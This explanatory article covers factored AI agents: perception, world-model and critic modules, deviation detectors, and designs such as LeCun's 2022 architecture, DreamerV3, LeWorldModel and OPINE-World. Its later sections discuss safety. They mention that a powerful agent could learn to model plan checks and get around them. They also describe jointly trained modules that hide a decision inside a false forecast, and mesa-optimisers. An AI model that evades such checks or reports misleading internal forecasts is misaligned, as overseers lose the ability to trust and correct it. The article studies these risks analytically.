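# Factored AI agents: separate perception, world-model and critic modules, and whether they make agents easier to inspect

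## What a factored agent is and how it notices deviations

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In a monolithic agent, one neural network maps observations to actions and has no parts with assigned functions. A factored agent consists of separate modules with assigned functions and defined interfaces. Usually one module estimates the current situation, another predicts how an action will change it, and a third scores the result. Supporters of this design argue that people can inspect such an agent more easily and rely on it more, partly because it can compare the predicted result of each action with what happens next and treat a large gap as a sign of trouble.

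Many current robot controllers are close to monolithic. A vision–language–action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of predictive models in robotics, point out that this direct mapping has no explicit mechanism for tracking the task, anticipating delayed consequences or comparing alternative actions. A large network trained only to output good actions may well learn something like a forecast, but the design has no separate output for that forecast that an engineer could log and check against what actually happens.

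### The modules

The perception module turns raw observations into an estimate of the current state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, start from a history $h_t$, meaning every observation up to time $t$ and every action already taken. The module computes

$$z_t = e(h_t).$$

The perception module needs the history because the latest camera image rarely contains everything that matters. For example, a box that has slid behind a pillar is still in the room. The output $z_t$ is the latent state, a learned vector of numbers that the agent uses to represent the state of the world. Some designs instead use named quantities, such as joint angles. Training determines what the numbers in a learned latent state encode, and none of them has to correspond to anything people have a word for. The latent state is also not the same as the physical state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues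 note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to choose the safe action.

The world model predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t).$$

The hat marks a prediction. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026), a method for robot control, uses a latent model of this form. Other world models output a spread along with the best guess, which gives the agent an estimate of its own uncertainty. To predict several steps ahead, the agent feeds $\hat z_{t+1}$ back into $f$ with the next action and repeats. Errors can accumulate over these steps.

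A critic scores states, plans or actions. For a predicted state, the score is $c(\hat z_{t+1})$. A value critic estimates future cost or reward, while a checking critic accepts or rejects a proposal. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, describe a value critic in an architecture LeCun proposed in 2022, where a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" measures how bad a state is and a trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, define a verifier as a mapping from a context and a candidate to a score, which may be a number or a yes or no. Both kinds of critic fit that definition, but a planner uses a value critic's numbers to rank candidates, while a "no" from a checking critic blocks a candidate regardless of its rank.

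The actor, or planner, proposes or searches for actions. In the simplest case it tries out candidates in the world model and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost:

$$a_t = \arg\min_a \, c(f(z_t, a)).$$

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the planner and the reward outside the world model, though both use its predictions. An engineer can then ask whether the predictions are accurate without first settling whether the goal is right.

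### A push that falls short

Suppose a warehouse robot has to push a box 40 cm along the floor to a loading mark (all numbers here are invented). The perception module locates the box at 0 cm. The planner considers a gentle, a firm and a hard push, which the world model predicts will move the box 15, 40 and 70 cm. The value critic scores each push by the predicted distance between the box and the mark, where lower is better, giving 25, 0 and 30. The checking critic rejects any plan that would move the box past 60 cm, where a walkway begins, which rules out the hard push. The planner picks the firm push, and the robot carries it out. The perception module then locates the box at 5 cm instead of the predicted 40 cm.

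The deviation is the gap between what the world model predicted and what perception then reports:

$$d_{t+1} = \lVert z_{t+1} - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert.$$

Here it is 35 cm. A deviation detector is a rule that raises an alarm when the deviation, or the model's own uncertainty, passes a threshold. With a threshold of 10 cm, the alarm goes off. (A lower threshold would catch more failures and produce more false alarms.)

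| Part of the agent | What a person can read off | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Perception module | Box at 0 cm before the push, 5 cm after | Whether the box is really there |
| World model | The firm push should move the box 40 cm | Which weight or friction the figure assumes |
| Value critic | Predicted cost 0, cost after the push 35 | Whether distance to the mark is the right thing to count |
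| Checking critic | The push passed the walkway rule | Whether the rule covers the hazard at hand |
| Deviation detector | A gap of 35 cm against a limit of 10 | What caused the gap |

The last row is hard to diagnose because several different causes would each produce the same 35 cm. The box may be heavier than any in the training data, in which case the world model is wrong. It may have caught on a ridge in the floor that nothing in the agent represents. The arm may have delivered only a fraction of the force the planner requested. Or the box did move 40 cm, and the perception module is tracking a different box. An engineer needs further evidence, such as a force reading from the arm, to distinguish these causes. Chu and colleagues connect the difficulty to Duhem–Quine holism, the thesis in philosophy of science that an observation can test assumptions only as a group.

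A deviation of zero can mislead too. The formula compares two outputs of the agent, since $z_{t+1}$ also comes from the perception module, so it doesn't compare the prediction with the world itself. Suppose perception infers the position of the box from how far the arm has travelled. If the arm slides over the top of the box, perception outputs the predicted 40 cm and no alarm is triggered, although the box has not moved. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent modules fail together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues see the same risk in designs where prediction and action, or prediction and scoring, share representations and data.

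The prediction also has to take the action into account. A box sliding 40 cm is normal only after a push. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), who developed the *CheckVLA* monitor for mobile robots, argue that alarms based on observations alone have no reference for separating the expected effects of an action from unexplained changes. They also treat a single large gap between prediction and observation as weak evidence, because contact, sensor noise and objects blocking the camera's view all cause short-lived gaps. Their system therefore checks the pattern over several steps before it intervenes.

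The warehouse deviation is easier to interpret than most because it is measured in centimetres. When $z$ is a vector of several hundred learned numbers, the deviation is a distance in a space without units. From a reading of 0.8 where 0.3 is usual, an engineer could tell that the scene differs from the prediction, but not that a box fell short. Recovering that kind of detail takes extra components. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built for a real robotic crane that can run on outside cameras alone. Its world model predicts the crane's next state, and the system divides each error by the model's predicted spread, so an error counts for less where the model was unsure. Another network estimates hidden properties of the crane, such as motor strength, and a decoder turns the estimate back into named quantities.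 With noisy camera data, this method identified the failing motor in 88% of cases, for faults within the range covered in training. The decoder could learn to name these quantities because training took place in a simulator, where the designers knew every motor's strength.

### What an alarm sets off

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) follows the usual formal set-up, in which a monitor computes one number from the run so far and raises an alarm the first time that number exceeds a threshold. How the system responds to the alarm is a separate design choice. The robot can stop. On the crane, a lamp turns from green to red and the human operator handles the response.

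Replanning lets the robot continue after a deviation. Many VLAs execute a "chunk" of actions without checking new images, so the robot carries on with the remaining movements even if it drops an object. In CheckVLA, an alarm makes the same VLA rewrite the part of the chunk that there is still time to change. DREAM-Chunk keeps several candidate chunks and follows the one whose predicted state is closest to the observed state, so it cannot recover in a way that the policy never proposed. According to Wang, Cheng and colleagues, some systems return to an earlier subtask and restart from there when no continuation of the plan would work.

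The agent can also hand control to a person. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which does this when the current state is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, within a fixed limit on interventions.

Finally, the agent can revise the model, which Chu and colleagues distinguish from replanning. Replanning leaves $f$ unchanged, so if the warehouse box is heavier than the world model allows for, a robot that only replans will push again, expect the box to move 35 cm and move it perhaps 4 cm. Revision changes $f$ so that the next prediction for this box is lower. Chu and colleagues reserve it for systematic failures that replanning cannot fix, and they require the system to trace the failure to a cause and test the change before adopting it. This caution makes sense because one deviation can have many causes. If the camera was at fault, an automatic revision would make a correct world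 model worse.

### Separate wiring and separate functions

The modules described so far are parts of a design, and a trained network may not divide its work the same way. Researchers use two notions of modularity to discuss this. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, define structural modularity as the degree to which a network consists of discrete groups with much denser connections within groups than between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which parts of the network perform specialised and distinct functions, and those parts may not match the densely connected groups.

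*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes structural modularity from the matrix of connection weights and functional modularity from the correlations between neurons' activities. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) calls the relationship between the two unclear. In small networks whose wiring they could control exactly, Béna and Goodman found that separate wiring does not in general guarantee separate functions.

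Functional modularity might also arise in a monolithic agent, where nobody built it in. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) requires that two functions rely on separable machinery, not just that they activate different neurons. Under the paper's "linear" version of this standard, two functions can share neurons and still count as separable if a linear change of coordinates puts their computations into independent subspaces. A factored agent could therefore lack functional modules despite having been built from separate components.

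### Training together or apart

How engineers train the modules affects what they end up doing. In joint training, one error signal adjusts several modules at once. This works when the modules are differentiable, meaning the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change the final error. This information is called the gradient. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes LeCun's six modules as differentiable, with each able to pass the gradient to the modules upstream of it. A perception module trained this way learns to encode whatever helps the modules after it. The crane detector relies on this, since the world model's prediction errors shape how the system encodes motor strength.

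Modules trained on a shared error signal can depart from the roles their labels describe, as long as the whole system performs well. The perception module can also output the same vector for every scene, which makes the world model's predictions trivial and every deviation zero. Designers who train the two together therefore need an additional objective or constraint that keeps information in $z$.

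Modules trained separately each learn from their own target, and engineers often freeze each one before connecting it to the rest. Liu and colleagues do this with the encoder and world model in CheckVLA, so that training the policy cannot alter the monitor that checks it. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) instead predicts future states in the policy's own internal representation, because that representation keeps the observation and the instruction together. This makes the monitor somewhat less independent, since it also lacks any information the policy fails to encode.

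### Readable and faithful outputs

A module's output can be easy to read but misleading. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example from image understanding. The network checks sentences such as "All the dogs are black" by running a small program: one module finds the dogs, another keeps only the black ones, and further modules count both sets and compare the totals. Each module that locates objects outputs a probability for every candidate box in the image, which anyone can inspect. On one image the network correctly answered "false", yet the "find" module had missed a dog because it was doing part of the filtering itself. The modules had been trained only on whether the final answer was right, and the network could get that answer even when a module did part of another's job. Giving modules their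 own training targets reduced the problem.

Subramanian and colleagues call a network module-wise faithful when each module has learned its intended operation. For an agent, the definition needs a second condition, so a module is faithful if its outputs match its label and the rest of the agent relies on its stated function. The warehouse robot can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose its screen shows "box at 5 cm", and a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal state, correctly extracts that figure from $z$. The planner may still base its choice on other numbers in the same vector, perhaps ones that encode the colour of the floor. Researchers use the term leakage when a module's output carries information beyond what it is supposed to carry. An engineer can look for it by changing only the part of $z$ that encodes the box's position,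 from 5 cm to 40 cm, and checking whether the robot still plans another push.

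## Designs that split the agent into modules

### Vision, memory and controller

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent with a learned model of its surroundings and a separate controller (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) made this design work on raw images in *World Models*. Their agent remains a standard teaching example. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses it to show how engineers can train perception, prediction and control separately and then recombine them.

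The agent drives a simulated racing car that it sees from above. Its vision part, a perception module, compresses each frame into a latent state $z_t$ of 32 numbers. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it together with a decoder that rebuilds the frame from those numbers, so $z_t$ had to keep most of what the picture showed. The memory part is the world model. It carries a hidden state $h_t$, a running summary of the drive so far, and outputs a probability distribution over the next latent state, $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$. The controller sets the steering, accelerator and brake with one linear formula:

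$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t \; h_t] + b_c.$$

The vision part has about 4.3 million parameters, the memory about 420,000 and the controller only 867. The first two were trained without reward. The design has no critic module. An evolutionary search trained the controller by trying many settings of its parameters and favouring those that earned the most reward.

With $z_t$ alone, the controller averaged 632 points and wobbled through sharp corners. With $h_t$ added, it averaged 906, above the 900 needed to solve the task. The controller doesn't compare possible futures. It reads $h_t$, the internal state from which the memory computes its forecast, rather than the forecast. A decoder can turn the forecast into a picture of the road ahead, but even if that picture looks right, the controller may be steering by information in $h_t$ that the picture doesn't show.

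The agent has no deviation detector, though one would be easy to add. The memory's distribution already shows how unlikely each new frame was, but the design doesn't use this information.

### LeCun's 2022 architecture

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a fuller division of labour in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He writes that almost all of the paper's ideas had appeared elsewhere and that he aimed to assemble them into a consistent whole.

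| Module | Job | Trained or hard-wired |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task and sets subgoals | LeCun leaves open how it learns to choose subgoals |
| Perception | Estimates the current state from sensor signals | Trained |
| World model | Fills in what perception misses and predicts the results of proposed actions | Trained, mainly by predicting what comes next |
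| Intrinsic cost | Measures how bad a state is at that moment | Hard-wired |
| Critic | Predicts future intrinsic cost | Trained |
| Actor | Searches for low-cost action sequences, or reacts at once | The search is a fixed procedure, the reactive policy is trained |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | LeCun suggests a known type of trainable memory but leaves the details open |

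When the agent plans, it goes through one cycle of cost minimisation:

1. The perception module estimates the current state $s[0]$, and the cost module scores it.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions $a[0], \ldots, a[T-1]$.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one at a time: $s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores: $F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$.
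5. The actor changes the sequence to lower $F$. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times.
6. The actor sends only the first action, or the first few, to the motors. The agent then observes the result and plans again.
7. The memory stores the states and costs, which later serve to train the critic.

The warehouse robot now has two pushes to get the box to the 40 cm mark, and the cost after each push is the remaining distance. The actor first proposes two gentle pushes, which the world model predicts will leave the box at 15 cm and then at 30 cm, for a total cost of $25 + 10 = 35$. Making the first push 1 cm longer brings the box closer at both steps and lowers the total by 2, while lengthening the second push by 1 cm lowers it by only 1. These two rates are the gradient, and the actor follows it by lengthening the first push most. It settles on one firm push to 40 cm and no second push, at a predicted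 cost of 0. Dawid and LeCun point out that the agent can work this out without trying anything in the real world, because the cost function is part of the agent. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards for what it did, would have to try the pushes to learn how well they work.

Gradients work poorly where a tiny change in an action has a sudden effect, such as tipping the box over, and LeCun suggests other search methods for those cases. Uncertainty also makes the search harder, because the world model can represent several possible outcomes of each step. With $k$ outcomes per step, there are $k^t$ possible futures after $t$ steps. Three outcomes at each of ten steps give 59,049 futures, so the actor has to sample or prune them.

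The architecture can also plan at more than one level. Meta AI illustrates this with a cook making crêpes: the upper level plans to mix ingredients and fry the batter, and the lower level works out the hand movements for each step. A list of subgoals would be much easier to review than a list of motor commands, but the subgoals in this design are learned vectors, so somebody would still have to translate them.

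#### What the cost module fixes and what it learns

The total cost of a state is a weighted sum of hard-wired terms $IC_i$ and trainable critic terms $TC_j$:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i \, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j \, TC_j(s).$$

For a robot, an intrinsic term might measure excessive force on an arm or a low battery. LeCun insists that learning must never change these terms, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. It retrieves a stored state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost at a later time, and training reduces the squared gap between that cost and the critic's prediction, $\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$. If an arm wedged against a box has often led to an overload a few seconds later, the critic will learn to assign a high cost to the wedged position before any overload occurs.

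The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so it can raise or lower the influence of a hard-wired term without altering the term itself. LeCun warns that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make an agent's basic drives hard to control, including any terms that serve as safety guardrails. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal.

#### Acting without a plan

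Planning takes a lot of computation, and LeCun's agent has a single world model that can serve only one task at a time. The actor therefore has a second mode, in which a policy module maps the estimated state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost module. The policy learns to copy actions that planning produced earlier. An engineer can review a planned action by looking up the predicted states and their costs, but a reactive action leaves no such record. In this mode, the agent is close to a monolithic one with a separate perception module.

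LeCun assigns no module to detect deviations. In the reactive mode, the world model may predict the next state and use the difference from the real one as a training signal, but that difference doesn't trigger an alarm or stop an action. He does write in his introduction that animals pay special attention to percepts that conflict with their world model, since these may signal danger. He also suggests giving the agent a separate model of its own body, whose movements are easier to predict than the rest of the world. That could help with the ambiguous 35 cm gap in the warehouse, because an error in the body model would suggest a problem with the arm rather than the box.

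#### Claims about safety

LeCun later made the cost module central to a claim about safety. In slides, LeCun (2023) divides the objectives into a task objective, which measures distance from the goal, and a guardrail objective, made of immutable terms meant to ensure safety. In a 2025 talk in Paris, discussed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design, unlike large language models, which developers make safer through fine-tuning (further training on examples of wanted behaviour). He has since left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs (Becher 2026, *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*). On its website, the company promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails", but offers no experiment to support this.

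The wording hides a choice that matters. If a guardrail is one term in a sum, as in the 2022 formula, a plan with a large enough saving elsewhere can still win despite violating it. If planning is "subject to" the guardrail in the mathematical sense, no saving can compensate for a violation, and the guardrail works like the checking critic that ruled out the hard push. Either way the guardrail scores predicted states, so a world model that wrongly predicts an empty walkway will get a dangerous plan through. (Critics have also questioned whether anyone can write suitable intrinsic costs at all.)

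### What the world model learns to predict

Several teams have built agents around a learned world model, and their designs differ most in what that model must predict during training. DreamerV3 (Hafner et al., 2023) predicts images and rewards. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and TD-MPC2, a method for continuous control such as robot movement, predict rewards and values, where a value is an estimate of total future reward. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026, with LeCun as a co-author) presents a model that uses no reward and predicts only its own next latent state.

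| Design | What the world model learns to predict | What a person can read without extra tools | Deviation detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber | Next latent state, in a space trained to rebuild images | Decoded images | None |
| LeCun's 2022 proposal | Next latent state | Total cost and hard-wired cost terms | None, errors only adjust the world model |
| DreamerV3 | Image, reward, whether the episode continues | Decoded images, predicted reward | None while the agent acts |
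| MuZero | Reward, value and likely good moves | Those numbers and the moves it searched | None |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward, value and next latent state | Predicted reward and value | None |
| LeWorldModel | Next latent state only | Distance to the goal, in learned units | None in the planner, tested separately |

The training target determines what the latent state has to contain, and a person inspecting that state with a probe can recover only the information in it. Suppose the warehouse robot's reward depends only on the distance between the box and the mark, and someone is standing in the walkway. A model trained to reconstruct the camera image scores worse if it leaves the person out, but a model trained only to predict reward can leave the person out without penalty, provided the person never affected the reward in training.

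DreamerV3 is the easiest of the four to inspect. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the Dreamer line merges the vision and memory of the 2018 agent into one jointly trained part. A separate actor and critic then learn from imagined sequences of latent states, which anyone can decode into pictures. The pictures may leave out small objects, which cover so few pixels that omitting them adds little to the model's training error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also warn that a compact latent state may compress information about a hazard until it is hard to audit. After training, DreamerV3 acts through its policy without searching over futures, so there may be no imagined plan behind a particular action. Training does compute the gap between the state predicted before an image arrives and the state inferred afterwards, which is close to a deviation, but the finished agent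 does not use that gap as an alarm.

MuZero plans by tree search, trying out moves and replies in its learned model and following the promising branches further. The model does not reconstruct images, and its latent states only have to support accurate predictions of reward, value and good moves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe this as trading complete reconstruction for usefulness in decisions. An engineer can see which moves the search considered and how it valued them, but not what position each latent state represented.

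The usual deviation doesn't work for MuZero either. Its training doesn't require the latent state predicted for a move to match the one perception computes after the move, so the distance between them has no clear meaning. A monitor would have to compare predicted and received rewards instead, and in many games the received rewards are zero until the end. The deviation suits TD-MPC2 better because TD-MPC2 is trained to make the predicted latent state match the newly encoded one. It plans a few steps ahead with its world model and uses a value critic to estimate the return after those steps.

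LeWorldModel keeps only the latent prediction. An encoder of about 5 million parameters turns each image into 192 numbers, and a predictor of about 10 million estimates the next 192 from the current ones and the action. Maes and colleagues train both together on

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

The second term, SIGReg, keeps the encoder from giving every image the same vector by pushing the vectors for different images to spread out in a Gaussian distribution.

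To plan, the agent encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final state lies close to it. This distance serves as the critic. Its formula is fixed, but the space in which it is measured is learned, so finding out why one state counts as closer to the goal than another requires an added tool, such as a probe or a decoder. Maes and colleagues trained probes on a task in which the agent pushes a block on a flat surface. A linear probe's estimates of the block's angle had a correlation of 0.90 with the true angle, and a small neural network's had a correlation of 0.99. In a robot-arm task, a decoder trained afterwards recovered the overall scene but lost finer details, such as the angle of the gripper.

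The model's surprise, another name for the deviation, rose sharply in all three test environments when an object jumped to a random place. When an object changed colour, the rise was weaker and not statistically significant. This low sensitivity to colour suits a planner that only needs to know where things are, but a monitor built on this model could miss a warning lamp turning red.

LeCun defends this loss of detail in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He argues that no model can predict every pixel of a video, so a useful one has to find a representation that drops what it cannot predict. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking the position of each molecule. The comparison is fair for prediction, but a detail that is hard to predict can still be important for safety. For example, a child running into the road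 is hard to predict and should not drop out of the representation.

Other designs make predictions that people can view directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite Genie, which generates video that responds to actions, and OccWorld, which predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. Video can look convincing even when its physics is wrong. Maps of occupied space make it easy to check a planned path for collisions, but they depend on the system having detected and tracked the objects.

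Planners that act briefly and then replan also tend to hide deviations. LeWorldModel carries out the first few planned actions, takes a new image and plans again, and MuZero, TD-MPC2 and LeCun's planning mode follow the same pattern. If a push falls short, such an agent plans another from the new position, like the warehouse robot that only replans. Engineers like this method because it often corrects the error, but the agent can fail the same way ten times in a row without recording that anything was wrong.

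### World models written as programs

A world model can also be source code. In WorldCoder, which Hao Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model writes a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward, and revises it when the predictions don't match what the agent observes. A person can read the program's rules directly. However, WorldCoder needs someone to supply an accurate description of the scene's objects and their properties (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026, *OPINE-World*), and most cameras supply only pixels.

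In OPINE-World, the agent writes one program to extract objects from the screen, a second to predict how an action changes them and a third to predict reward. It also keeps notes in plain language for ideas that are still too vague to program. Courtis and colleagues tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal from the screen.

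Here a deviation triggers a definite response. The programs have to reproduce the whole record of play, which means that for every past step $\ell$

$$\hat T(\hat s_\ell, a_\ell) = \hat s_{\ell+1} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat R(\hat s_\ell, a_\ell, \hat s_{\ell+1}) = r_\ell.$$

If the program predicts that a block will slide one square to the right, but the block stays put because a gate is closed, the agent abandons its plan and briefly collects related failures. A language model then rewrites the code to account for them, and the agent resumes planning once the new version fits the record. The loop therefore includes Chu and colleagues' requirement that a system test a revision before adopting it. The agent also keeps statistics on what each action does to each type of object. In a game without randomness, mixed results for the same action suggest that the description lacks a distinction,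 such as whether the gate is open.

On the benchmark, which measures how efficiently an agent uses its actions compared with people, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on its own and 78.4% within OPINE-World, while GPT-5.5 went from 0.5% to 84.3%. Courtis and colleagues also found that code organised around types of object was easier to repair and generalised better than one large transition function. Passing the replay check shows only that the program fits what has happened so far. A repair may rewrite the program that extracts objects as well as the one that predicts their behaviour, so the agent can remove a mismatch by changing how it describes the scene.

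The equality test in OPINE-World allows no error because the games are exact. Robots have noisy sensors, so a block's predicted position will never exactly match the measurement. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li et al., 2026) adapts the approach to this setting. Its agent starts with a physics engine that already handles motion and contact, and writes code only for what the engine lacks. In one task, the robot builds a bridge from glued blocks, but the engine does not model glue. The agent adds a rule that counts how long two blocks have touched and joins them once the count passes a threshold. This count is a hidden state that explains why two pairs of blocks that look identical behave differently when the robot lifts them.

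The agent doesn't know how long the glue takes to cure, so it keeps a range of plausible values and simulates each plan under many of them. If a plan succeeds in 18 of 20 simulations, for example, the agent estimates a 90% chance of success. When the result depends too heavily on the curing time, the agent can run an experiment first.

To detect deviations from its plan, EMPIRIC attaches expected outcomes to each skill, such as `Attached(a, b)` after gluing, and checks them when the skill ends. An outcome counts as unmet if it is more likely false than true given the noisy observations. When an outcome is unmet, the sequence stops by default, and the agent chooses whether to replan, experiment, update its estimates or edit the program. An engineer reading the log would see which named expectation failed, which is far more specific than a latent distance of 0.8. Liang and colleagues report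 that EMPIRIC completed every run in five simulated domains and needed fewer steps than the three alternatives, one of them modelled on WorldCoder.

Named checks cover only the outcomes they were written to test. In EMPIRIC, the same language model writes both the missing physics and the expected outcomes. If it leaves out the fact that a glue softens near a heater, the simulator will lack the effect and the plan will probably lack a check for it. Separate modules should prevent this kind of common-mode failure. The checks also run only after a skill has finished, so the robot could knock over a neighbouring block halfway through and still pass. The code that people can read doesn't explain the language model's own choices, such as why it edited the program instead of repeating the experiment.

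## The argument that a factored agent is easier to understand

Supporters of these designs often say that a factored agent is easier to understand without spelling out why. The argument needs four premises:

1. Each module computes what its label says.
2. People can read the module's states.
3. The agent's actions come about through those states.
4. Someone who understands the parts understands the whole.

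If all four hold, a person can read and check a plan before the agent carries it out. In the warehouse, an engineer would see that a plan puts the box in the walkway and cancel the push before the box moves. With a monolithic agent, the engineer might not notice the problem until the box is in the walkway.

Soon after LeCun published his architecture, Vendrov (2022) argued in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* that the design makes interpretability much easier, because the agent plans explicitly and its world model only predicts. Once people can decode the world model's hidden states, which he thought feasible, they can see what the agent is about to do and refuse any plan that contains a catastrophic state. He granted that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model these checks and get around them, but still thought the structure gave the defender a big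 advantage.

The claim is that a factored agent is easier to understand than an unfactored one, which can be quite hard to understand. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes agents built on language models where pieces of a world model are scattered across prompts, network weights, stored documents, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect and update. A single component that produces all the forecasts is an improvement on this, even if reading it takes a lot of work.

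### Whether a module keeps to its label

Vendrov himself was unsure how cleanly training would keep the modules apart. If designers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator could start to learn implicit policies, meaning choices about what to do that are made by a module with a different job.

Suppose firm pushes sometimes tip the box over. The value critic does not account for tipping, but the shared training signal penalises it. Training can reduce the penalty by making the world model wrongly forecast that a firm push sends the box to 55 cm. The planner then favours gentle pushes, and fewer boxes fall over. The agent has improved, but the decision to avoid firm pushes is now hidden in a false forecast, which will mislead an engineer who reads it about where a firm push sends the box.

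LeCun never directly says in his paper that he would train the whole agent this way, and Vendrov corrected his post after a reader pointed this out. Vendrov still suspected some joint training, because the design lets gradients flow from the cost into the world model and because the configurator has to learn how to adjust the other modules.

A more drastic worry is that a module could become a mesa-optimiser, a learned component that searches for ways to achieve its own objective. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, thinks this is likely to result from training a model for good predictions alone. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), he argues that such training rewards a model for simulating the world, finding the requested fact within the simulation and putting it into a form people understand. He expects the last two steps to require general problem-solving ability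 once the simulations become complex.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, disagrees. In the discussion under Vendrov's post, he said he was moderately optimistic that a world model can remain just a world model and a value function just a value function, because designers can tailor each one's data structure and learning algorithm quite narrowly to its job. Another participant added that the agent as a whole is already an optimiser, so developing a second one inside it during training would help less. Someone else replied that each module may need to optimise something to do its job well.

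Nobody in that exchange had experimental evidence. Byrnes's view seems more plausible for some designs than for others. A hidden policy has few chances to form during training if the world model learns only from its own prediction errors and engineers freeze it before connecting it to the policy, as in CheckVLA. There are many chances if the world model also receives gradients from the cost.

### Whether anyone can read the states

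A module can do exactly its job and still be unreadable. One critic of Vendrov's post said the world model was still "a big old pile of vectors" and saw no reason why the usual interpretability methods should work better on it than on any other network. Vendrov conceded that decoding the states might be hard, but thought it would still be much easier than working out what an agent is trying to do from a policy network's activations.

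Ruthenis goes further and argues that tools for reading and editing an AI's world model would be enough to align it, even if its plans and values remained opaque. In his account, alignment is difficult largely because people care about abstract things while training usually rewards whatever is easy to measure. With a readable world model, the warehouse designers could find the concept "someone gets hurt" and define the goal in terms of it, instead of relying on a motion sensor in the walkway. They could then retrain the existing agent on that goal, or keep only the world model and either train a new policy on it or write the search procedure by hand.

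He gives two main reasons to think that reading the world model is feasible. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world favours certain ways of summarising it, so different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, many of which people would recognise. The second is that every part of the agent that uses the world model must be able to look things up in it, so the contents need a consistent format, and whoever works out that format can read the whole model rather than one feature at a time.

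Ruthenis admits that the evidence on whether networks have such a unified world-model is mixed. He cites ROME, a method for editing facts in language models. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a language model's answers about the tower place it in Rome, but its answers about Rome don't mention the tower. A language model that kept all its facts about Rome in one place should not behave like this. Ruthenis suspects the evidence is mixed partly because researchers have failed to find the unified world-model and partly because current systems aren't capable enough to need one. The example is about language models, though, whereas a factored agent at least has a designated place for its world-model.

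A commenter pointed out that there are many ways to divide the same world into concepts, and that training determines which ones the AI learns. This looks like a harder problem for him, because no tool will find a concept such as "someone gets hurt" if it never helped with prediction. So the people looking for good concepts would also need a say in how the world model learns.

Ruthenis also separates a world model into a store of concepts and an engine that runs simulations with them, and most of his arguments for readability apply only to the store. He is less sure that people could follow a particular simulation as the AI runs it. This matters a great deal for checking plans, since a plan under review is a simulated future. An engineer might be able to read what the robot knows about boxes and walkways but be unable to follow its simulation of what will happen to a particular box.

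#### A world model without an agent

Ruthenis has since proposed removing the agent altogether. In *Research Agenda* (2025), he sets out to build a powerful world model in a symbolic language, with no policy attached. People could consult it for knowledge such as how to align other AI systems. He compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

Ruthenis proposes a compression process that would search for the shortest description of a large and varied body of data, measuring length in a language people already understand, such as Python. The shortest description wouldn't repeat a fact, so it should use higher-level concepts to capture what many details have in common. Learned weights would make the description long, because every parameter counts towards its length. If the best description needs an unfamiliar language, the process would first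 have to define that language in Python, and he expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps that people can follow.

Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models mostly failed. He answers that the search can include non-symbolic steps as long as it produces a symbolic model, and he points to human minds as proof that a rich model can be readable to the person who has it.

Three subproblems remain. He says the theory for the first, learning an abstraction from many examples of it, is well developed. He understands conceptually how to recognise a known abstraction in unfamiliar data, but has no formal treatment of it. He has only preliminary ideas for sorting raw data into sets from which a system could learn abstractions. He optimistically estimates that the whole project will take three to five years.

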